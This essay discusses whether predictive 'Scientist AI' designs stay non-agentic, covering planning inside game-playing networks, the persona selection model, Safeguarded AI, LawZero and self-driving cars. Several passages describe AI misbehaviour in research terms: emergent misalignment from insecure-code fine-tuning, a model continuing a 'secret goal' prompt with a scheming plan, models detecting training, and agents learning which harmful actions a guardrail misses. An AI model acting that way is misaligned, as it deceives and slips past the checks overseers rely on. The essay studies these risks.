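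Leela's training makes the result more relevant to the first condition than it may seem, because the network learned to predict which moves the tree search would explore most, along with who would win. It came to do some of the planning itself, which isn't surprising, since looking ahead is an obvious way to predict a planner's choices. The result doesn't suggest that learning to predict rainfall would have the same effect. Consequence-invariant training also requires fixed training data, and Leela's data wasn't fixed. Leela networks guided the searches that produced it, so the training loop as a whole favoured winning.

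A network can have a planning mechanism and still not act on its results. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the state of each layer of the same network into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer picked the right move and the final output didn't. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, but the later layers shifted towards safer play, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. When the network evaluated the positions after both moves, it gave the correct move the better winning chances 97% of the time, so its choice usually contradicted its own prediction. Steering the network away from safer play restored the correct move in 72% of the puzzles.

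In this case, a habit of caution overrode a correct calculation, and the network missed a checkmate. Its output didn't reflect what it had computed. This is a problem for anyone inspecting a Predictor, because a harmless answer is weak evidence that the calculation behind it was harmless.

### Planning without a separate world model

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy through trial and error without building a separate world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets the result influence its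 actions.

The researchers first trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's internal state than when given the picture of the board. Together, their outputs formed connected routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network often replaced it with another. Forcing the agent to stand still for five steps made the routes more accurate, as expected if it was still searching.

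In the strongest test, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plan directly. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They then edited the agent's internal state to mark the short route as one that the agent wouldn't use. Edits to the final layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of the first set, compared with 27.8% for random edits of similar size. In the box levels, these edits worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits. Edits to the first layer had a much weaker effect on boxes, working 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random edits.

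Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism from the weights of a similar network. Of its 96 channels (grids of internal numbers laid over the board), 59 store the planned paths. Erasing the values those channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

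The weights that extend a path by one square also encode how far each action moves things, which is part of a world model. Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the path channels, and these stop a path or erase its last few squares. An engineer couldn't remove the planner from this network and keep the world model, because the two share some weights. The researchers found similar weights in four other networks trained from different starting points. When they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, the agent solved a level 40 squares wide after training only on boards 10 squares wide.

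### MuZero and models shaped by reward

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a separate world model and planner, but training ties them together. One network encodes the current situation as a list of numbers, and a second predicts how an action will change those numbers and what reward will follow. A third suggests promising actions and estimates future reward. A tree search uses all three to choose a move. Training compares the model's predictions with the real rewards, the search's choices and the estimated values, but not with what the agent later sees.

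The idea behind this is value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives the correct expected reward for each of them, even if it gets other things wrong. This makes the model simpler, since a model of a video game needn't reproduce the background, but the reward then determines what the model represents. Imagine a reservoir system whose reward depends only on the water level, and whose overflow drain sometimes floods a neighbour's cellar. A value-equivalent model can treat a flooded cellar and a dry one as the same state. If the town later added a guardrail to protect the cellar, the guardrail couldn't use that model to predict flooding. A model trained to predict images from a camera in the cellar would have to distinguish the two states, though it would also use capacity on details such as the wallpaper. LeCun's latent models fall in between. They can be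 trained without a reward, but they can still lose details that matter for safety, as the driving study showed with obstacles.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how close MuZero gets to value equivalence in two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 agents for each. Reward predictions were very accurate for the first steps but got worse further ahead, even for the agent's own policy. The predictions were also worse for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training badly misjudged the better policies the same agents learned later, so searching an early model for longer might not have found those policies.

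In another test, the search had to explore all actions evenly instead of starting from MuZero's suggestions. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with a perfect model. MuZero's suggestions normally keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The system depends on this limit on choice, which nobody designed as a safety measure.

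MuZero's world model is therefore poorly suited to reuse in other systems. It is reliable mainly for a planner that behaves like the one it trained with, so a new planner or goal could lead to situations it predicts badly. He et al. suspect that models trained to predict observations would generalize better from limited data, but they didn't test this.

### Whose goals a text predictor has

Language models learn to predict and to act from the same data. For example, a log might read "Level 37.8 metres. The operator starts pump A. Level 38.1 metres." Predicting the last sentence requires a world model, and predicting the middle one requires a model of the operator's policy. Both models come from one joint distribution over observations and actions, as Zhu points out, so training to predict the next word teaches both. Even Scientist AI, which would rewrite such text as claims about who did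 what, would have to model the operator's choices to predict them.

*The Persona Selection Model*, an essay by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, starts from the fact that text is full of people who want things. They argue that a language model, while learning to predict text, learns to simulate a huge range of characters, including their beliefs and goals. Developers then train it further to answer as one character, the Assistant. On this view, an assistant's goals are best understood as those of a character in a story that the network is generating.

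Some odd results from training fit this account well. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code when users ask for ordinary code can also make it express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, although the code is essentially the same. A person who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while one who does it on request may just be following instructions, so the two datasets are evidence of different characters. The account also fits evidence from inside the networks, where features that are active when a model reads about sycophantic or secretive people can make the Assistant behave the same way when researchers switch them on. Anthropic has also described patterns of activity, which it calls persona vectors, that control a model's character traits.

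Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe two opposing views of the network behind the Assistant character. In one, the network runs the simulation like an operating system and has no stake in what the Assistant wants. In the other, the network is like a masked shoggoth (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction) that has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because that serves them.

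Fine-tuning evidence shows that characters matter a great deal, but it doesn't rule out the shoggoth, since a hidden agent could play a character consistently. Apparent signs of a hidden agent are also hard to interpret. When researchers started one of Claude Opus 4's private thoughts with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training rewarded such a goal. Writing about dangerous AI often uses paperclips as an example, so the model was probably filling in what a scheming AI would say.

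One recent experiment separates a character's choices from those of the model playing it. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six language models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decisions, they compared what the character did with the model's default, which was what the model did when they removed the character's personality and aims but kept the name, location and factual memories. On about three decisions in four, the default was already something the character might have done. On one in six, the default was to hold back where the character would have pressed on. Only seven of the 240 replayed stories ended with someone achieving a goal, even though interviews during the stories showed that the characters' personalities were intact.

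So something in the model persists whichever character it plays. This could be a disposition of the underlying network, which would favour the shoggoth view, or the Assistant character still influencing the model while it plays another role. We can't tell which from this experiment, because all the defaults came from models that had already had assistant training. Repeating it on models trained only to predict text would help.

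If goals belong only to characters, Scientist AI leaves them out of its answers, because it reports probabilities for facts and never speaks as a character. If the network itself can have goals, the outcome depends on where they come from. Removing reinforcement learning would also remove the goals that arise from it, but goals that arise from predicting text might remain even after the text is rewritten.

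### How far inspection reaches

None of these inspections tests the first condition directly. The Sokoban network and MuZero learned from reward, Leela learned to predict a planner, and the assistants were trained further to behave in particular ways. The findings show that planning can appear in a network even when nobody built a planner into it. Researchers would have to train networks under the rules that Bengio and colleagues propose, then inspect them, to learn whether planning also appears when a network only predicts the world. They would need many networks, because the safety bound depends on how often training produces a dangerous one. If five networks trained from different starting points were all free of hidden goals, the true rate of dangerous networks could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

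Researchers would also have to know what to look for. Bush and colleagues could guess that a Sokoban plan would assign directions to squares, with only five possibilities for each. Nobody has a list like that for plans about the real world. Even in Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't work out what 21 of the 96 channels do. If a probe finds nothing, the network may have no plan, or it may store the plan in some other form.

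Inspection is more useful for checking the second condition, that the limit on choice binds the whole system. If Leela's engineers set the external search to zero, the network still looks several moves ahead. The Sokoban agent keeps improving its plan while it stands still. Capping the search that designers can see therefore doesn't cap all the search that takes place, and only inspecting the network reveals the rest. But the second condition also covers whatever people connect to the network afterwards, such as a script that turns a forecaster into an agent, and inspecting the network can't reveal that.

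## What happened to projects that tried to build such systems

The fourth condition requires a system useful enough that nobody loosens the limit. Whether a system meets it depends partly on what builders lose by keeping the limit. The evidence comes from two research programmes, Britain's Safeguarded AI and Canada's LawZero, and from self-driving cars, which are already on the road. Three cases are too few to estimate how often limits survive, but they show some of the pressures on builders and which parts of a design builders dropped first. A design that failed when tried is also different evidence from one that its builders set aside before trying it.

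### Safeguarded AI cancels its specialised AI

When Dalrymple published the original thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024, the programme aimed to demonstrate AI doing economically valuable work behind a gatekeeper in safety-critical industries, and to use that demonstration to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Work began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA now puts the programme's backing at £59 million. One strand was to build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, another was to develop specialised AI that could use those tools, and a third was to apply the results to real equipment and operations.

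ARIA abandoned the specialised AI in November 2025, shortly before applications closed for the strand's second phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities the programme was about to pay for. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth selecting, and agreed immediately when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping. The £18 million set aside for this strand went to the tools instead.

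The design never required a special AI to propose plans, because the gatekeeper doesn't rely on the proposer being trustworthy. A commercial model can propose them if it is good enough at writing proofs, so this decision isn't evidence against the gatekeeper.

The next cancellation is more relevant to the fourth condition. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, which were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA said rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If developers had kept their most dangerous models private, most companies might have been able to use them only through a gatekeeper. Once anyone can use a powerful model through a chat window, companies have an alternative. For example, a water company could get a pump schedule from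 a chatbot the same day, while using the gatekeeper would mean paying engineers to model its river and accepting that the gatekeeper will refuse some good plans.

Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple, who is now the programme's technical adviser. In ARIA's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to produce software and other designs with machine-checked proofs. The toolkit's first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

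In 2025, Dalrymple gave two reasons for this choice: results come faster in information technology than in physical industries, and AI is enabling more people to attack power grids and water systems through the internet. A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, had already produced formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. The effort of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the system, but AI might now do much of that work.

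The new plan avoids the hardest part of the old one, which was modelling physical systems. A firewall's behaviour depends mostly on code that engineers can read, while a reservoir's depends on rain, pipes and people. A verified firewall would be a real achievement, but it would not show that anyone can model a reservoir well enough to trust a certificate. The proofs also cover the AI's output and place no general limit on the AI itself. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will use the toolkit in training, because it is harder to get faulty code past a proof checker than past a set of tests. This could make general-purpose models more capable and their code more reliable.

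The earlier projects on physical systems are continuing to their scheduled end. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools based on the models. But the larger trials that might have tested whether companies would tolerate a gatekeeper's refusals won't take place under Safeguarded AI. The programme changed its priorities before its central design could succeed or fail. Demand for that design depended on a market forecast that turned out to be wrong.

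### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero began in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). It already planned to use Scientist AI to block risky actions by AI agents, as Campus Technology reported in *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

This is still the immediate goal, but the eventual product is undecided. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), LawZero's vice-president Catherine Saine mentions adding the method to other companies' models, and perhaps one day offering a new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to reach 100 within a year.

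LawZero hasn't yet reported a trained Predictor. Its research page contains mainly arguments for the design, along with an experiment on existing language models rather than on Scientist AI. The experiment found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often detect when researchers had masked some of their internal activity or added noise to it. This matters for safety because some training methods use similar masking, so a model might learn to recognise when it is in training. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

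Bengio described two planned tests in the interview with 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would use the new method to train small models (under 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether deception declines as training continues. The larger model would be closer to something a company could use, but the safety theorem wouldn't apply to it.

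Both tests need to measure how much capability a model loses when it is made more honest, because companies will want to know this before adopting the method. LawZero has already had trouble measuring this. Bengio said that most open-weight models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. If a model's score falls by five points after Scientist AI training, researchers can't tell whether the new method made it less capable or only removed an advantage it had on the test. Fine-tuning a second copy on unrelated text for the same number of steps would help separate the two effects.

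Bengio agreed that using a Scientist AI as a monitor would roughly double the computation needed if the monitor had to match the agent it checked. A guardrail might need less because it can specialise in predicting harm, but it could then meet the requirement of being at least as capable as the agent only if predicting harm turns out to be easier than acting well. Companies could still add a guardrail without changing how they train their own models, so it is easier to persuade them to adopt one than to accept a complete replacement.

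LawZero's funding has shifted towards governments. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, and on 16 September LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries would provide up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, as the news site BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

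LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect its safety work from market and government pressure. Unlike most AI companies, it can afford to develop a cautious product that few people buy. But the new commitment is several times what it had raised from donors, and Canada's AI minister presents the investment as a way to strengthen the country's own AI capacity. A government that wants an alternative to American models may eventually prefer an agent to an adviser, though nothing in the announcements suggests that either government has asked for an agent.

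### The case that agents will win

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that systems limited to giving information will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act. If the essay is right, LawZero's basic design will lose customers however safe it is.

Part of the argument concerns speed. If an AI needs 200 steps to repair a failed computer network and a person takes five minutes to approve each one, the approvals add almost 17 hours. A company that lets its AI act without approval will restore its network much sooner, so its competitors will be tempted to do the same.

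Gwern's more ambitious argument, about intelligence, treats every problem as a reinforcement-learning problem, because even a system that only answers questions has to choose what to compute, which data to learn from and when to stop. A system that learns to make these choices well should outperform one that doesn't. Suppose a pump overheats above one of 1,000 possible speeds and engineers want to know which. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range will find the answer in 10 tests, while 10 tests at random speeds would leave about 170 candidates on average.

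Bengio replies that a system can use a good predictor to choose experiments without training the predictor to pursue goals. The Predictor gives the probability of each result, ordinary code calculates which test would be most informative, and the Guardrail rejects tests that might hurt somebody. In the pump example, the code would pick the middle speed every time. The safety argument assumes training on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't cover a Predictor that repeatedly trains on the results of its own experiments.

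Bengio and colleagues apply the same principle more widely, placing whatever agency a system needs in explicit code that people can audit. This works well where a simple rule is enough, but less well where the best choices are hard to write down, which is where Gwern expects learning to help most. The Scientist AI design already leaves some choices to learning, because its Explainer learns which statements to consider. Training rewards the Explainer for good explanations of past data, so the design can gain some of the benefits Gwern describes without rewarding effects on the world.

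Readable code also doesn't make the system's decisions predictable. A ten-line program could use the Predictor to rate 1,000 pump schedules and run the one with the highest rating. An auditor could understand every line without knowing which schedule the program would choose, because that depends on the Predictor's ratings. An audit can establish the program's goal, how many options it compares, and that it always calls the Guardrail, but not that the highest-rated option is safe.

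The code may also need a lot of computation. Suppose a program considers 20 actions at each step, estimates both success and harm for each, and averages each estimate over eight sets of explanatory statements. It would need 320 evaluations to choose one action, while a trained policy might need one. Bengio expects better reasoning to make Scientist AI more capable than current models, which could justify some extra computation, but LawZero hasn't yet published an experiment that tests this.

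Bengio largely agrees with Gwern about demand. In the interview, he said that people are demanding and building agents with goals, and that presenting Scientist AI mainly as a system without agency was partly a failure of communication. LawZero now intends to build an agent after it builds the guardrail.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

The design starts with a program that queries the Predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then uses the answers to choose an action. For the reservoir, it might request the probability that a schedule will keep the water between 38 and 40 metres without damaging a pump. This is close to the conversion that critics had raised as a danger of the original design, and that Bengio and colleagues themselves warned about in 2025.

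Bengio wants to make the conversion without losing the safety guarantees. If developers trained an agent separately from its guardrail, a clever agent could learn which harmful actions the guardrail mistakenly allows. LawZero would instead use one network for both jobs and control how it learns each. Training would avoid optimizing the policy heavily where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain, and the system would reject actions when it had low confidence in its answer.

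Training the guardrail and the policy together removes an adversary, but it also makes them more likely to share the same mistakes. If the network wrongly predicts that rapid switching is safe, its guardrail will approve the schedule that its policy proposes, while a separately trained guardrail might have caught the error. The plan therefore seems to rely on the network accurately estimating where it is likely to be wrong. In the driving experiment by Kwon and colleagues, the planner's measure of uncertainty hardly helped it to detect missing obstacles, though LawZero proposes a different way of training such a measure.

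Bengio says the mathematical guarantee doesn't need accurate uncertainty estimates. Under the guarantee, the agent would be extremely unlikely to achieve any harmful goal that a randomly initialised network could achieve only by extraordinary luck. Training pushes the network away from such goals, because pursuing them would require large departures from the correct probabilities. This extends the reasoning behind the Predictor's safety bound, but the agent is a harder case because a useful agent must achieve many difficult goals that a random network can't. A proof has to show that training provides those abilities without also making the agent likely to achieve difficult harmful goals. LawZero said in July 2026 that it was researching how to extend its work to agents.

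Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford. A few hundred million dollars might pay for a convincing demonstration, but training a full-scale system from scratch would cost billions. The money would have to come from companies, governments or very large donors. If an AI company built the agent, the company would decide whether to keep or loosen the agent's limits while under the competitive pressure that LawZero was set up to avoid.

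Bengio thinks companies would adopt a method that was both safe and competitive, because it would be in their commercial interest. He sees a lack of attention as a bigger obstacle than a lack of money, since the leading developers are focused on small improvements to their current methods. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that a company falling behind might have more reason to try a different method. This is plausible, but such a company would also be under strong pressure to release the result quickly.

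### Self-driving cars

Neither LawZero nor Safeguarded AI has deployed its central design, so they provide no evidence of what happens to limits on the decision-maker once customers depend on the product. Self-driving cars provide a partial comparison. For years, most developers built the driving software as a chain of modules. One module turned data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, another predicted where each object would go, and a planner chose a path that avoided the predicted positions.

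Using separate modules for perception, prediction and planning made faults in self-driving cars easier to trace. If a car braked too late for a cyclist, engineers could check whether it had failed to see the cyclist, predicted the wrong path or planned badly. But the modules could pass on only the information that engineers had thought to include. For example, an object list might give a pedestrian's position and speed but omit that she was looking at her phone.

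Prediction and planning are also hard to separate in traffic, because other drivers react to what the car does. Suppose a car is trying to join a motorway, and the prediction module forecasts that a van will keep its speed, leaving too small a gap. The planner waits, although the van's driver would have slowed down if the car had started to merge. Engineers can give each possible plan to the prediction module, but with 50 plans and 20 nearby vehicles, the module must make 1,000 forecasts several times a second.

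Joint training addresses both problems by using errors in the final driving decision to adjust every earlier stage. Tesla trains a single network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, defended this approach in October 2025. He argued that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are hard to define, and that human judgements are hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use the oncoming lane to avoid it.

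In December 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, described a system that passes learned internal representations between components and can train them together, but also produces readable descriptions of objects and roads. A separate layer in the car checks the planned path before the car follows it. In January 2026, Nvidia described a system for a Mercedes-Benz car in which a jointly trained network does most of the driving while a conventional modular system runs beside it. An evaluator hands control to the conventional system when confidence in the network is low. The conventional system resembles the backup controller in Dalrymple's plan, but without a proof that it can always recover.

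Developers of these cars gave up the internal separation between prediction and choice to improve driving, though Waymo and Nvidia kept an independent check on the result. This favours designs that limit what a system may do over those that rely on keeping its parts separate. Tesla's choice shows that developers can abandon even an intermediate stage that people can read, although in 2025 Tesla still required a human driver to supervise the system it sold to the public.

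A check is easier to keep in driving because a collision is easy to define, a car can usually slow down or stop if the check rejects a path, and a crash exposes the company to regulators and lawsuits. Harm is harder to define for an AI that gives political advice or conducts research, and its customers may not notice the damage for years. Its developer would therefore have less reason to keep paying for a check that mostly slows the product down.
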